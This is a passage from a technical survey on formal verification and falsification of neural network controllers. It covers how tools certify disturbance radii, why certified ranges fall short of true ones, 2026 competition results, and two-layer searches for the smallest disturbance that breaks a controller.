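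A variant called α-CROWN avoids this particular jump. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that α-CROWN treats the slope of the lower line as a variable to optimise. In the example, a slope of 1 gives a proof at every bound up to 1.5.

The result can also change because tools simplify sets that have become too complicated, and a slightly larger set may be simplified differently. Tools that split a problem also have to decide where to split. For example, the verifier by Akinwande and colleagues treats the disturbance at every step as a separate input. It can split the range of a state at any step or fix whether a neuron is active, and it uses heuristics to choose among these options. With a slightly larger bound, the heuristics may make a better choice, so that the proof finishes within the time limit. If that limit is in seconds, even the same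 query may succeed on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. Limiting the number of subproblems instead makes the results easier to reproduce.

Some methods are monotone by construction. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) uses monotone inclusion functions, which means a larger input box never gives a smaller output box. Plain interval arithmetic also has this property, so bisection in the drift example can't miss a larger verified bound.

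Non-monotone results never invalidate a proof. If a tool verifies a bound of 1.2, every smaller bound is also safe, even those for which the tool returned "unknown". The only risk is that bisection misses a larger bound that the tool could verify. A simple remedy is to test a few more bounds between the result and the smallest falsified bound.

Whether the property actually holds can be non-monotone if the search varies something other than the disturbance bound. Junnarkar and colleagues search for a region that the state can never leave, and a small region may fail where a larger one passes. In the drift example with gusts of up to 0.2 m, a drone within r of its line can be up to 0.5r + 0.2 away at the next step, so it is guaranteed to stay within r only if r is at least 0.4 m. An interval of ±0.3 m therefore fails, while ±0.5 m passes. Junnarkar and colleagues start at 95% of the largest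 region that fits in the training box, which reduces the risk of ending up among regions that are too small. Bisecting on the torque disturbance for a fixed region would avoid the problem.

### Sweeps, step-by-step searches and direct optimisation

The simplest alternative is to test every point of a grid. Covering [0, 1] in steps of 0.001 takes 1,000 queries instead of ten, but a grid shows where answers are non-monotone, and all its queries can run in parallel. A coarse grid followed by bisection combines the advantages of both methods. In the DeepPoly example, a grid with steps of 0.3 up to 1.8 includes 1.2 and 1.5, which the tool verifies, and bisection can then refine the range above 1.5. Seven parallel computers can also speed up bisection by testing seven evenly spaced bounds at once. Each round then cuts the range to an eighth, so a thousandfold reduction takes four rounds.

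Another option is to increase the bound in small steps until the tool fails. Tran and colleagues did this in 2019 for a car with a neural network controller that has to brake before an obstacle. They divided the initial distance to the obstacle into 10 m ranges and, for each range, raised the initial speed until NNV could no longer prove safety over 50 steps, or about 3.3 seconds.

| Initial distance (m) | Largest verified speed (m/s) |
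|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 |
| 20–30 | 7 |
| 30–40 | 8 |
| 40–50 | 10 |
| 50–60 | 15 |
| 60–70 | 19 |
| 70–80 | 21 |
| 80–90 | 24 |
| 90–100 | 26 |

They give the error of these speeds as plus or minus one search step. That error applies to the highest speed the tool can verify. The true limit may be much higher, because the search stops at the first "uncertain" result. By their braking formula, a car that brakes fully from 15.8 m/s stops within 10 m, while the verified speed for the nearest range is 4 m/s. The tool's conservatism may not explain the whole difference, because the network may brake less hard than it could and the specification requires a safety margin.

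Filling the table in steps of 1 m/s from zero takes 143 queries. Bisection between 0 and 35 m/s, the highest speed considered, would have taken six queries per distance range, or 54 in total, for the same precision.

Enlarging the range in small steps is more attractive if each query has to check only the newly added part. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges a certified region ring by ring and reports the size of the last region it could verify. The inner region needs no new proof because the condition to be proved, that an energy-like function decreases, applies to each state separately. Checking only the new ring is not enough for a disturbance bound over several time steps, because a run can combine one gust from the ring with smaller gusts from inside it.

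A sweep over an unknown constant can miss failures between the tested values, as the example of the swinging load showed. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) addresses a similar problem for a network that steers a car from camera images. It divides the range of disturbance strengths into sub-intervals and bounds the steering error over each entire sub-interval, so the worst bound holds for every strength in the range. Narrower sub-intervals give tighter bounds but require more queries.

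Direct optimisation calculates the limit instead of testing candidates. The exact formula by Saoud and colleagues does this for linear loops, but most neural network controllers have no such formula. Even when optimisation works for a fixed bound, letting the bound vary can make the problem much harder. Junnarkar and colleagues also tried a method that encloses all nonlinear parts in quadratic inequalities. For a fixed region size, this gives a convex problem that computers solve quickly. If the size varies too, the problem contains a product of two unknowns and is no longer convex, so they bisect here as well. The whole search took about two seconds but certified an area of only 0.16, compared with 8.2 for α,β-CROWN with the same controller.

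The verifier described by Li and colleagues can also minimise a function over a box, using certified lower bounds to guide the search and returning the best point found. In principle, one could use it to minimise the size of the disturbance over all runs that violate the specification. The best point would then give a breaking radius, and the lower bound would give a certified radius. However, the optimiser would have to handle a constraint on the run itself, and the example Li and colleagues give, which plans a sequence of commands, constrains only the inputs.

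An improvement that takes less computation is to use the size of the safety margin as well as the verdict. In the drift example, the enclosure at step 3 reaches 0.3375 m for ε = 0 and 5.0875 m for ε = 1. A straight line through these two values crosses 1 m at ε = 0.1395, exactly the tool's limit. For most controllers the relationship is not linear, but interpolation can still provide better candidates than the midpoint. The tool must still verify each candidate.

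### Several parameters at once

Bisection varies a single number, so when several quantities are uncertain, the usual solution is to fix the shape of a box around their nominal values and scale it by one factor s. The half-width for quantity i is s times a weight cᵢ. Bisection then finds the largest s for which the tool verifies the whole box, and the result depends on the weights.

Suppose the drone's motors in the drift example may be weaker or stronger than planned, so that a command u moves the drone by bu. The constant b is 1 nominally and lies between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. For ρ up to 1, the slowest correction leaves a = 0.5 + 0.5ρ of the drift after each step, so the drone is safe as long as

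0.1a³ + ε(1 + a + a²) ≤ 1.

The table shows the largest boxes that a perfect tool would certify for three choices of weights, with values rounded down.

| Change in b that counts as much as 0.1 m of gust | Gust bound ε (m per step) | Half-width ρ for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.521 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.432 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.312 | 0.93 |

None of these boxes contains another, so the best choice depends on the application. An engineer who knows the motors well but expects strong wind would prefer the first. The weights should therefore reflect how uncertain each quantity is, for example by using its measurement error.

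Varying one quantity at a time can be misleading because the resulting ranges may not hold at the same time. With perfect motors, the drone tolerates gusts of up to 0.564 m. With gusts of up to 0.3 m, it tolerates any b from 0 to 2, so the motors can fail completely. Both results are correct, but if the motors fail completely, three gusts of 0.564 m can push the drone to about 1.79 m from its line.

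The full answer is the frontier of all certified boxes that can't grow in one direction without shrinking in another. To trace it for two quantities, one can choose ten values of ρ and bisect on ε for each, which takes about 100 queries. For five quantities, choosing ten values for each of four and bisecting on the fifth takes about 100,000 queries. Monotonicity makes some of these queries unnecessary, because every box inside a verified one is safe and every box that contains a falsified one is unsafe.

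### What to report with a certified radius

A certified radius is meaningful only when stated with the conditions of the search. In the drift example, interval arithmetic certifies 0.139 m per step over three steps but only 0.018 over five. Over six steps it can't prove safety even without wind, although the true radius is still 0.507. If the drone starts exactly on its line, the certified radius over three steps rises from 0.139 to 0.210.

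A report should therefore state:

- the closed loop, the specification, the initial set and the horizon;
- the disturbance class, including where the disturbance acts, how its size is measured and whether it can change at every step;
- for several parameters, the nominal values and weights;
- the tool, its version and all settings, including those for splitting and simplifying sets;
- the time limit per query and the hardware;
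- the starting range, the tolerance, and the answer and running time of each query.

Published studies often omit some of these. Tran and colleagues do not give the size of their search step, though the whole-number speeds suggest 1 m/s. Junnarkar and colleagues name their hardware and list the physical and training parameters, but not the bisection tolerance or the verifier's time limit. A full statement for the worked example fits in a few lines: "Plain interval arithmetic, without splitting or a time limit, verified gusts of up to 0.1387 m per step that may change at every step. The drone starts within 0.1 m of its line and must stay within 1 m of it for three steps. The search started from [0, 1] with a tolerance of 0.001. The smallest bound that returned 'unknown' was 0.1396, and the smallest falsified bound was 1."

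## Why the certified range is smaller than the true one

In the three-step drift example, plain interval arithmetic certifies gusts of up to 0.139 m per step, although the drone withstands up to 0.564 m. Real tools are more precise, but they also certify less than the true range because each approximation enlarges the enclosure, and a larger enclosure reaches the unsafe set at a smaller disturbance bound.

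### Bounding each neuron separately

Many tools bound each ReLU neuron's output between two straight lines. For an input z between −r and r, Li and colleagues' general formula reduces to an upper line (z + r)/2 and a lower line αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Before the gust, the next drift is x + u = x − 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x). To bound it from above, a tool uses the lower line for ReLU(x), because that term has a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

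x + u ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.5(−x + r)/2 = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25r.

The right-hand side is largest at x = r, where it equals (1 − 0.5α)r. The lower edge follows by symmetry. With a gust of up to ε, the half-width of the enclosure therefore goes from r to (1 − 0.5α)r + ε at each step. The drift starts within 0.1 m and must stay within 1 m for three steps, which gives these radii:

| Slope α | Half-width after one step | Half-width after three steps | Certified radius (m per step) |
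|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r + ε | 0.1 + 3ε | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.75r + ε | 0.042 + 2.313ε | 0.414 |
| 1 | 0.5r + ε | 0.0125 + 1.75ε | 0.564 |

The last value equals the true radius. Changing one setting in the tool changes the answer by almost a factor of two, even though the controller stays the same. The lines with slopes 0 and 1 both miss the ReLU curve by up to r, but the line with slope 1 is exact at z = r, which is where the largest drift comes from.

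DeepPoly's choice between slopes 0 and 1 is a tie here, because the range is symmetric about zero. The software certifies either 0.300 or 0.564, depending on how it breaks the tie. The bound improves steadily as α rises, so the optimiser in α-CROWN ends at 1. According to Li and colleagues, one pass of bound propagation takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. A 20-step optimisation therefore takes at least 20 times as long as a single pass with fixed slopes.

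Other tools enclose the neuron in different shapes. Zonotope methods use parallel lines, which corresponds to α = 0.5 here, and Kochdumper and colleagues use a parabola. For this range, their formula gives (z + r)²/(4r), which is never below the ReLU curve and at most r/4 above it. In the drift example, the squared terms of the two neurons cancel. If each step restarts from a plain interval, the half-width becomes 0.625r + ε and the certified radius is 0.484. The parabola is better than the parallel lines but worse than two straight lines with the right slope.

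### Losing the link between state and command

The calculation above adds x to the command before taking the maximum. If a tool instead bounds the command separately and then adds the range of x, the ranking of the slopes reverses. The lines give the exact range of commands, −0.5r to 0.5r, with α = 0, but −r to r with α = 1. Adding the range of x yields half-widths of 1.5r + ε and 2r + ε, and the certified radii fall to 0.139 and 0.029, respectively. A tool that tunes its slopes to the network's output alone may therefore make the closed-loop result worse, because it would reject α = 1, the best slope for the closed loop.

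*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* explains that separate bounding treats the controller as an adversary, which could choose any command in its range whatever the state. It illustrates this with a small linear system:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂,

where the dot means rate of change. The paper looks for boxes that the state can never leave. To turn this into a question about a radius, we can add a disturbance of at most ε to ẋ₂ and ask up to which ε the state stays in the square from −1 to 1. The answer depends on what happens at the top edge, where x₂ = 1:

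- If the tool bounds the command separately, u can be anything from −6 to 6, and ẋ₂ could be as high as 1 − 2 + 6 = 5. The tool can't certify the square even without a disturbance.
- If it bounds the command on this edge only, u is at most 0 and ẋ₂ at most −1. It certifies disturbances of up to 1.
- If it substitutes the formula for u, then ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂, which is at most −3. It certifies disturbances of up to 3, which is the true radius.

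Interval embedding systems, the basis of immrax, apply the second and third ideas to neural networks. They replace a system of n state variables with one of 2n, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each original variable. A single simulated run of this larger system encloses all runs of the original. This is fast enough for a vehicle platoon with 200 state variables in total. Bounding the network at every integration step takes the most computing time. With CROWN, this time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

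Substituting the network's linear bounds into the plant also requires bounds on the plant's derivatives, so it takes longer. In a test on a bicycle model, substitution was more accurate than edge-by-edge bounding over short horizons, but its accuracy deteriorated over longer ones. Intersecting the results of the two methods was more accurate than using either alone.

Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, also preserve the dependence between drift and command. They describe a set by a polynomial in factors that each range from −1 to 1. If the drift is x = ra and the command is u = −0.5ra, both contain the same factor a, so their sum is exactly 0.5ra. Kochdumper and colleagues identify the loss of such dependencies as a weakness of the version of JuliaReach available at the time, which converted its sets to zonotopes before passing them through the network.

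### Replacing each set by a simpler one

Most tools also enclose the reachable set in a simpler shape at each step, and the excess carries over to the next, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, suppose a drone's position and velocity errors, in suitable units, rotate by 45 degrees at each step, as in an undamped oscillation, and gusts then add at most ε to each error. A square of half-width r turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square of half-width √2·r to contain it, so a tool that stores only upright boxes increases the half-width from r to √2·r + ε in one step.

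If both errors start at zero, this bound reaches 36.2ε after eight steps, but neither error can actually exceed 9.7ε. The tool therefore certifies just over a quarter of the true radius, even though the system is linear and each step uses the smallest possible box.

Zonotopes remove this loss because they can be rotated exactly. A zonotope is a sum of line segments, and in this example each gust adds two segments that the tool must keep in all later steps. Polynomial zonotopes grow much faster. In the formula by Kochdumper and colleagues, passing a set with 20 polynomial terms through a quadratic function gives up to 230 terms, and this growth happens in every layer. Tools therefore merge small terms into a simpler, slightly larger set. This brings back some of the wrapping, so the maximum number of terms also affects the certified radius.

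The method was nevertheless much faster than JuliaReach, an existing tool, when it appeared. On a benchmark called TORA, in which a swinging weight stabilises a cart on a spring, Kochdumper and colleagues' tool, CORA, took 13 seconds for the ReLU controller, while the published time for JuliaReach was 2,040 seconds. Both tools have since become faster. In the 2026 competition, on different hardware, CORA took 9 seconds and JuliaReach took 66.

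### Bounding the plant's nonlinearities

The plant's equations also contain products, sines and fractions that tools have to approximate. For a product xy with x between −r and r and y between −s and s, the standard linear bounds, called McCormick envelopes, differ from the true value by as much as rs at the centre. Doubling both ranges quadruples this error.

This can make an enclosure grow without bound. Suppose a controller halves the drift at each step, but approximating the plant adds r², so the enclosure's half-width goes from r to 0.5r + r² + ε, where ε is the disturbance bound. Starting from zero, the half-width never exceeds 0.25 as long as ε is at most 0.0625. With ε = 0.07, it is only 0.31 after 20 steps but above 18 after 35. A small increase in the disturbance bound can thus make the enclosure useless, even if the real system's behavior changes little.

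Taylor models reduce the error by using a higher-degree polynomial and an interval guaranteed to contain the remainder. CROWN-Reach inserts linear bounds on the network into a Taylor model of the plant, so the command remains a function of the state. But the number of terms grows rapidly with the degree and the number of variables. A polynomial in 13 variables, enough for the quadrotor's twelve states and time, has up to 560 terms at degree three and 8,568 at degree five.

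*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines the same two techniques in DiffReach, a tool that runs on graphics processors. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and a restricted set of quadratic ones, and puts everything else into the interval, so storage grows with the square of the number of states. This makes it fast enough for a robot to use while planning its movements, but Shen and Chou note that errors can accumulate over long horizons.

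The choice of polynomial matters too. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the midpoint of the range, and for some functions a higher degree makes it less accurate further out. The Taylor series of the sigmoid function around zero, for example, converges only for inputs between −π and π. On the range from −4 to 4, the degree-ten Taylor polynomial is off by as much as 3.46, even though the sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which spreads its error over the whole range, is off by at most 0.00044.

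Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, tested what this means for a closed loop. They changed only the type of polynomial and used bisection to find the largest initial set that each version could certify. (Their results were monotone on every grid they tried, so bisection was appropriate.)

| System | Certified half-width, Chebyshev relative to Taylor |
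|---|---|
| TORA with sigmoid or tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with damping 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Car-following with a tanh network | 1.05 |
| Plants with polynomial equations | 1.00 |

Computing the Chebyshev coefficients takes about as many operations as computing the Taylor ones. But the gain is far smaller than the difference in approximation error would suggest. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the set representation, which limits both versions equally. Once a tool approximates the functions well, the simplification of the sets becomes the main limit on the result. Even a modest gain can change the verdict, though. For one initial set of the damped oscillator, the Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 17 of 100 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved the specification. All these figures concern initial sets, and the effect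 on a disturbance radius could be larger or smaller.

### Covering a large set in one piece

All the approximations above are tighter on smaller sets, so tools split large sets and analyse the pieces separately. In the drift example, splitting helps even plain interval arithmetic. If each step cuts the range of drifts into n equal pieces, encloses each piece and merges the results, the half-width goes from r to (0.5 + 1/n)r + ε. Four pieces give a certified radius of 0.414, as good as the parallel lines, and eight give 0.484, as good as the parabola. A hundred give 0.557.

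Splitting only the initial set achieves less. Even if the tool divides it so finely that each piece is practically a single point, gusts widen each piece again from the first step, and interval arithmetic still can't certify more than 0.208. To certify more by splitting inputs alone, the tool would also have to split the range of gusts at every step. Halving that range at each step gives eight combinations over three steps and 2⁵⁰ over 50. For a disturbance radius, it is therefore usually better to keep the dependencies or to split and merge the states along the way.

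The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of uncertain variables. Cutting each of 12 variables in half gives 4,096 pieces, and cutting each into quarters gives almost 17 million. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. To limit the number of pieces, α,β-CROWN splits only where its bounds are inconclusive. Li and colleagues recommend splitting the variable with the largest product of width and slope in the current linear bound, since that variable contributes most to the uncertainty, but this heuristic does not always choose the best variable.

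### The 2026 competition results

The yearly competition tests these techniques on common benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results for ten of the twelve benchmarks, with times in seconds. Later sections cover the other two, on robot navigation and aircraft collision avoidance. A dash means the tool's results have no entry for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
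|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.12 | verified, 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | – | verified, 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.12 |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | – | verified, 7.1 |
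| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | falsified, 0.03 | verified, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | – | verified, 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | – | falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | – | falsified, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | contradictory, 0.9 | verified, 7.2 |
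| Quadrotor | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| CartPole | verified for a smaller initial set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

The results table lists immrax as "falsified" on attitude control, but the text describes a successful proof. Its times are not directly comparable with the others because it uses a continuous controller model. The last CROWN-Reach result is listed under "Balancing", which appears to be CartPole, a cart that balances a pole.

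Each entry is a verdict on one fixed initial set and gives no radius. The results are even less informative about disturbances, because only one of these ten benchmarks, a simple car model called the unicycle, includes one. That disturbance changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. If it stayed at its maximum in one direction for the full ten seconds and the controller didn't correct for it, the car would end up 0.005 from its planned position, a tenth of the 0.05 by which the initial positions vary. None of the ten benchmarks has an uncertain mass, friction coefficient or other plant constant.

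The double pendulum shows how much an "unknown" result depends on the tool. CORA returned "unknown" after less than six seconds, but CROWN-Reach proved the same specification by splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it with 72. A bisection using CORA's result would have lowered the upper bound of the search even though the system is safe at the tested point.

When a tool failed on the full initial set and its developers tried a smaller one, the results come closer to showing the largest set the tool can certify. CORA verified CartPole with each dimension of the initial set cut to 40% of its original size, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume because there are four uncertain variables. The certified scale is at least 0.4, but Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether 0.5 would also have worked. They suspect that the high control frequency makes CartPole difficult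 to verify. The network updates its command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 control periods, ten times as many as on the quadrotor benchmark, and each can widen the enclosure.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking, where CORA's enclosure exploded, to the nonlinear specification, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. The initial set also leaves little room for error. At its closest corner, 99 m from the target, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s. The initial velocities go up to 0.28 m/s in each of two directions, or 0.396 m/s combined, which leaves an initial margin of 0.007 m/s.

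If the range of initial velocities extends beyond 0.285 m/s in each direction, some starting states violate the limit immediately. JuliaReach proved the specification for initial velocities of up to 0.14 m/s, with the full range of positions. The true radius for the initial velocity therefore lies between 0.14 and 0.285 m/s, and a few more queries could raise the lower bound.

A full radius search would be practical on most of these benchmarks. At the published speeds, ten queries take less than a second with immrax on TORA, 38 minutes with CORA on CartPole and a little over two hours with JuliaReach on the double pendulum. However, the developers tuned their tools for each benchmark. JuliaReach, for example, uses error tolerances from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 and different splits for different problems. Settings that work for the published set may fail for a larger one, so a search with fixed settings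 could underestimate the largest range the tool can certify.

Certified radii would also make progress easier to see. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, and the main change is that JuliaReach is faster. If a tool's certified radius had grown by a third on every benchmark it already verified, its verdicts on those benchmarks would not have changed.

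## Searching for the smallest disturbance that breaks the controller

A certified radius is only a lower bound on the true radius. Falsification gives an upper bound, which tightens as the search finds smaller violating disturbances.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A pass or fail result gives an optimiser little guidance, especially when almost every run passes. Most falsification tools therefore score each run by its robustness value, which is negative if the run violates the specification. They calculate the score from the structure of the specification. For "speed at most 120" at a single moment, the score is 120 minus the speed. "Always" uses the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. "And" uses the lower of two scores, "or" uses the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

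*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search chooses ten numbers, consisting of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness value is 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, and the value is −0.21. A pass/fail result would not distinguish the first run from one in which the car never moves, but the robustness value shows that the first run came close to breaking the limit.

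The optimiser proposes inputs, simulates them and uses the scores to choose the next ones, until a score falls below zero. The min and max operations in the score create kinks and many local minima, so most tools use optimisers that need no derivatives. The score can also be flat. When a specification concerns which gear is engaged, for example, many inputs get the same score, and the optimiser has no direction to follow.

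### Why the smallest violation is harder to find

An optimiser that only minimises the robustness value tends to return large disturbances, because they cause worse violations. In the three-step drift example, where the drone must stay within 1 m of its line, the worst run with gusts of up to ε has a robustness value of 0.9875 − 1.75ε. If the search allows gusts of up to 1 m per step, the minimum is −0.76, at ε = 1. This is a real violation, but it gives a breaking radius of 1, while the true radius is 0.564.

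Adding a size penalty, cε, to the score does not make gusts just above 0.564 m the best choice for any weight c, because those gusts violate the specification only slightly. The total becomes 0.9875 − (1.75 − c)ε, so the best choice is still 1 m if c is below 1.75, and no gust at all, which violates nothing, if c is above 1.75. At exactly 1.75, all sizes score the same.

The problem therefore needs a constraint instead of a penalty. For a change δ in the plant's parameters, with nominal values δ₀, Zhang and colleagues write it as

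minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0,

where Γ(δ) is the lowest robustness value of any run under that change. Calculating Γ for a single δ already requires a search over runs, so one optimisation sits inside another.

### The two-layer search

Zhang and colleagues' method from 2024 keeps the two optimisations apart:

1. The outer layer proposes a batch of parameter changes, such as a heavier cart with a weaker motor.
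2. For each change, the program sets up a simulator with the new parameters.
3. The inner layer runs an ordinary falsifier on this simulator. It varies the initial state or the inputs and returns the worst run it finds.
4. The outer layer scores the change by its size and the robustness value of that run, so that small changes that cause a violation score best.
5. It stores the best violation so far and uses the scores to propose the next batch.

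A simple score for step 4 is the size of the change if the worst run violates the specification, and 1 plus the robustness value if it does not. This assumes that no allowed change is larger than 1. In the drift example, where the gust bound replaces the parameter change, a bound of 0.5 scores 1.11, 0.8 scores 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.6. Bounds just above the true radius now get the lowest scores, which are the best.

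Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the best ones. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, explains that the inner search continues after its first violation because the severity of the worst run helps guide the outer layer.

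If the inner search misses the worst run, the outer layer may classify a harmful change as harmless and return a larger one. The resulting breaking radius is less tight but still valid, because every reported violation comes with a run that anyone can repeat.

### Comparing worst-case runs

Two parameter changes of similar size can have almost the same worst robustness value even though one is closer to causing a failure. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues compare each change's worst run with the worst run of the unchanged system. They treat the two runs as lists of numbers, a and b, and calculate their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 if the lists are proportional and lower the more their shapes differ. They reason that a controller trained by reinforcement learning is fitted closely to its training system, so a worst run that looks very different suggests that the controller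 is close to failing.

Their example is the racing car from the section on the true radius, whose nominal steering and speed multipliers are 20 and 0.5.

| Steering, speed | Size of change | Worst robustness value | Similarity to nominal worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.566, 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 |
| 15.136, 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

The heuristic searches further in the direction of the first change because the similarity favors it, even though the second looks slightly more promising by size and robustness value.

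Cosine similarity ignores scale. If one drone drifts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m and another drifts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m, their similarity is exactly 1, although the second has almost reached a 1 m limit. The heuristic can therefore supplement the robustness value but not replace it.

### Results on six systems

Zhang and colleagues compared three searches on six systems, running each search three times with 10,000 simulations per run. The one-layer search used existing falsifiers and added the size of the parameter change to the robustness value. The two-layer searches tried 100 parameter changes with 100 simulations each. The table gives the smallest change that caused a violation in the three runs, on a normalised scale.

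| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not supported | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The plain two-layer search beat the one-layer search wherever both ran, though by only 1% on the water tank. The heuristic improved four results and made two worse. On cruise control, it found 110 violations instead of 43, but the smallest of the 110 was larger than the smallest of the 43. The number of violations is generally a poor guide to how small the smallest one is. On the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 and the plain two-layer search found only 54, but the smallest was among the 54.

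Three searches found breaking radii of 0.143, 0.102 and 0.068 for the CarCircle controller, which drives a car in circles between two walls. Each is an upper bound on the controller's true breaking radius, so only the smallest is useful. Readers can learn little about a controller from a breaking radius without a description of the search, because a large radius may only mean that the search was weak.

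Repeating the same search can change the result even more. In the 2023 experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried 100 parameter changes per run, chosen either at random or by CMA-ES. For a lunar lander with a conventional controller, the smallest violations in three random runs were 0.31, 0.03 and 0.24. The CMA-ES runs were more consistent, at 0.11, 0.04 and 0.09, but the smallest violation overall came from a lucky random run. For a conventional cruise controller that fails only in a small region, random choice found one violation in 300 attempts and CMA-ES found five.

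CMA-ES had no advantage on a Cartpole with a conventional controller, where the robustness value stays flat and then drops suddenly at the limit. On a fuel controller, neither method found any violation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this controller is robust over the whole parameter range supplied by Toyota, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

These distances are Euclidean, whereas a reachability tool usually certifies a box, so comparing them with certified ranges requires a conversion. The smallest box that contains a violating change has a half-width equal to the largest change in any single parameter. With two parameters, this half-width is between 71% and 100% of the Euclidean distance, so the published distance is still an upper bound on the half-width of a certifiable box, but not always the tightest one.

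### Disturbances that change at every step

A parameter change takes only a few numbers to describe, but a disturbance that varies over time needs new numbers at every step. Ait Si and colleagues write a disturbance sequence as ε times (δ₀, …, δ_{N−1}), where ε is its size and the δs describe its shape. If the disturbance acts on all 12 state variables of a quadrotor for 50 steps, describing its shape takes 600 numbers.

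Random sampling is a poor way to find a disturbance that breaks the controller. One drone in the section on the true radius does not correct its drift at all. It starts 1 m to the right of its line and must stay within 3 m of the line for ten steps, so its true radius is 0.2 m per step. If a tester samples gusts uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25 m, a quarter above the true radius, the ten gusts must add up to more than 2 m out of a possible 2.5 m to push the drone past its limit. The probability of that is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Over 20 steps, with gusts again up to a quarter above the true radius, it is less than 1 in 2 trillion. Yet a very simple sequence, a full gust to the right at every step, does so every time.

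Gradient-based search finds this sequence immediately. The final drift rises by 1 m for every metre added to any of the gusts, so all ten derivatives are positive and the search raises every gust to its upper limit. With a neural network in the loop, derivatives predict only the effect of small changes, so a search needs many steps and several starting points. If the controller chooses between a few fixed actions, a small change usually doesn't alter the action, and the gradient can be useless. An exact search is possible for such controllers, including some that balance Cart Pole from noisy sensor readings, as the next section explains.

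Splitting a disturbance into size and shape also lets the tester improve any violation that a search finds with little computation, by keeping the shape and reducing ε until the violation disappears. Suppose a random sequence has a largest gust of 0.25 m and a sum of 2.1 m. Scaling it down gives a breaking radius of about 0.238 m. To get closer to 0.2 m, the search has to change the shape.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

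*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents two methods that first train a surrogate, a fast substitute for the simulator. One trains a neural network to predict the system's behaviour, then uses gradients to find inputs for which the network predicts a violation. The other trains a decision tree that divides the possible inputs into regions and predicts a robustness value for each. This method then simulates random inputs from only the region with the lowest predicted robustness, and retrains the tree if none of them violates the specification.

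The decision tree found violations in 33 of 37 problems and the neural surrogate found them in 14, though the surrogate did not support many of the specifications. In a navigation task, only about one random run in 33,000 violates the specification. The decision tree found a violation in all ten attempts, taking 148 seconds on average, including the time to generate its training data. The gradient method succeeded in five of ten attempts and took about 18 minutes per success. In another problem, five cars driving in a line must not collide. None of the random test runs violated this specification, but the gradient method found a collision every time, taking half a second on average after half an hour of training.

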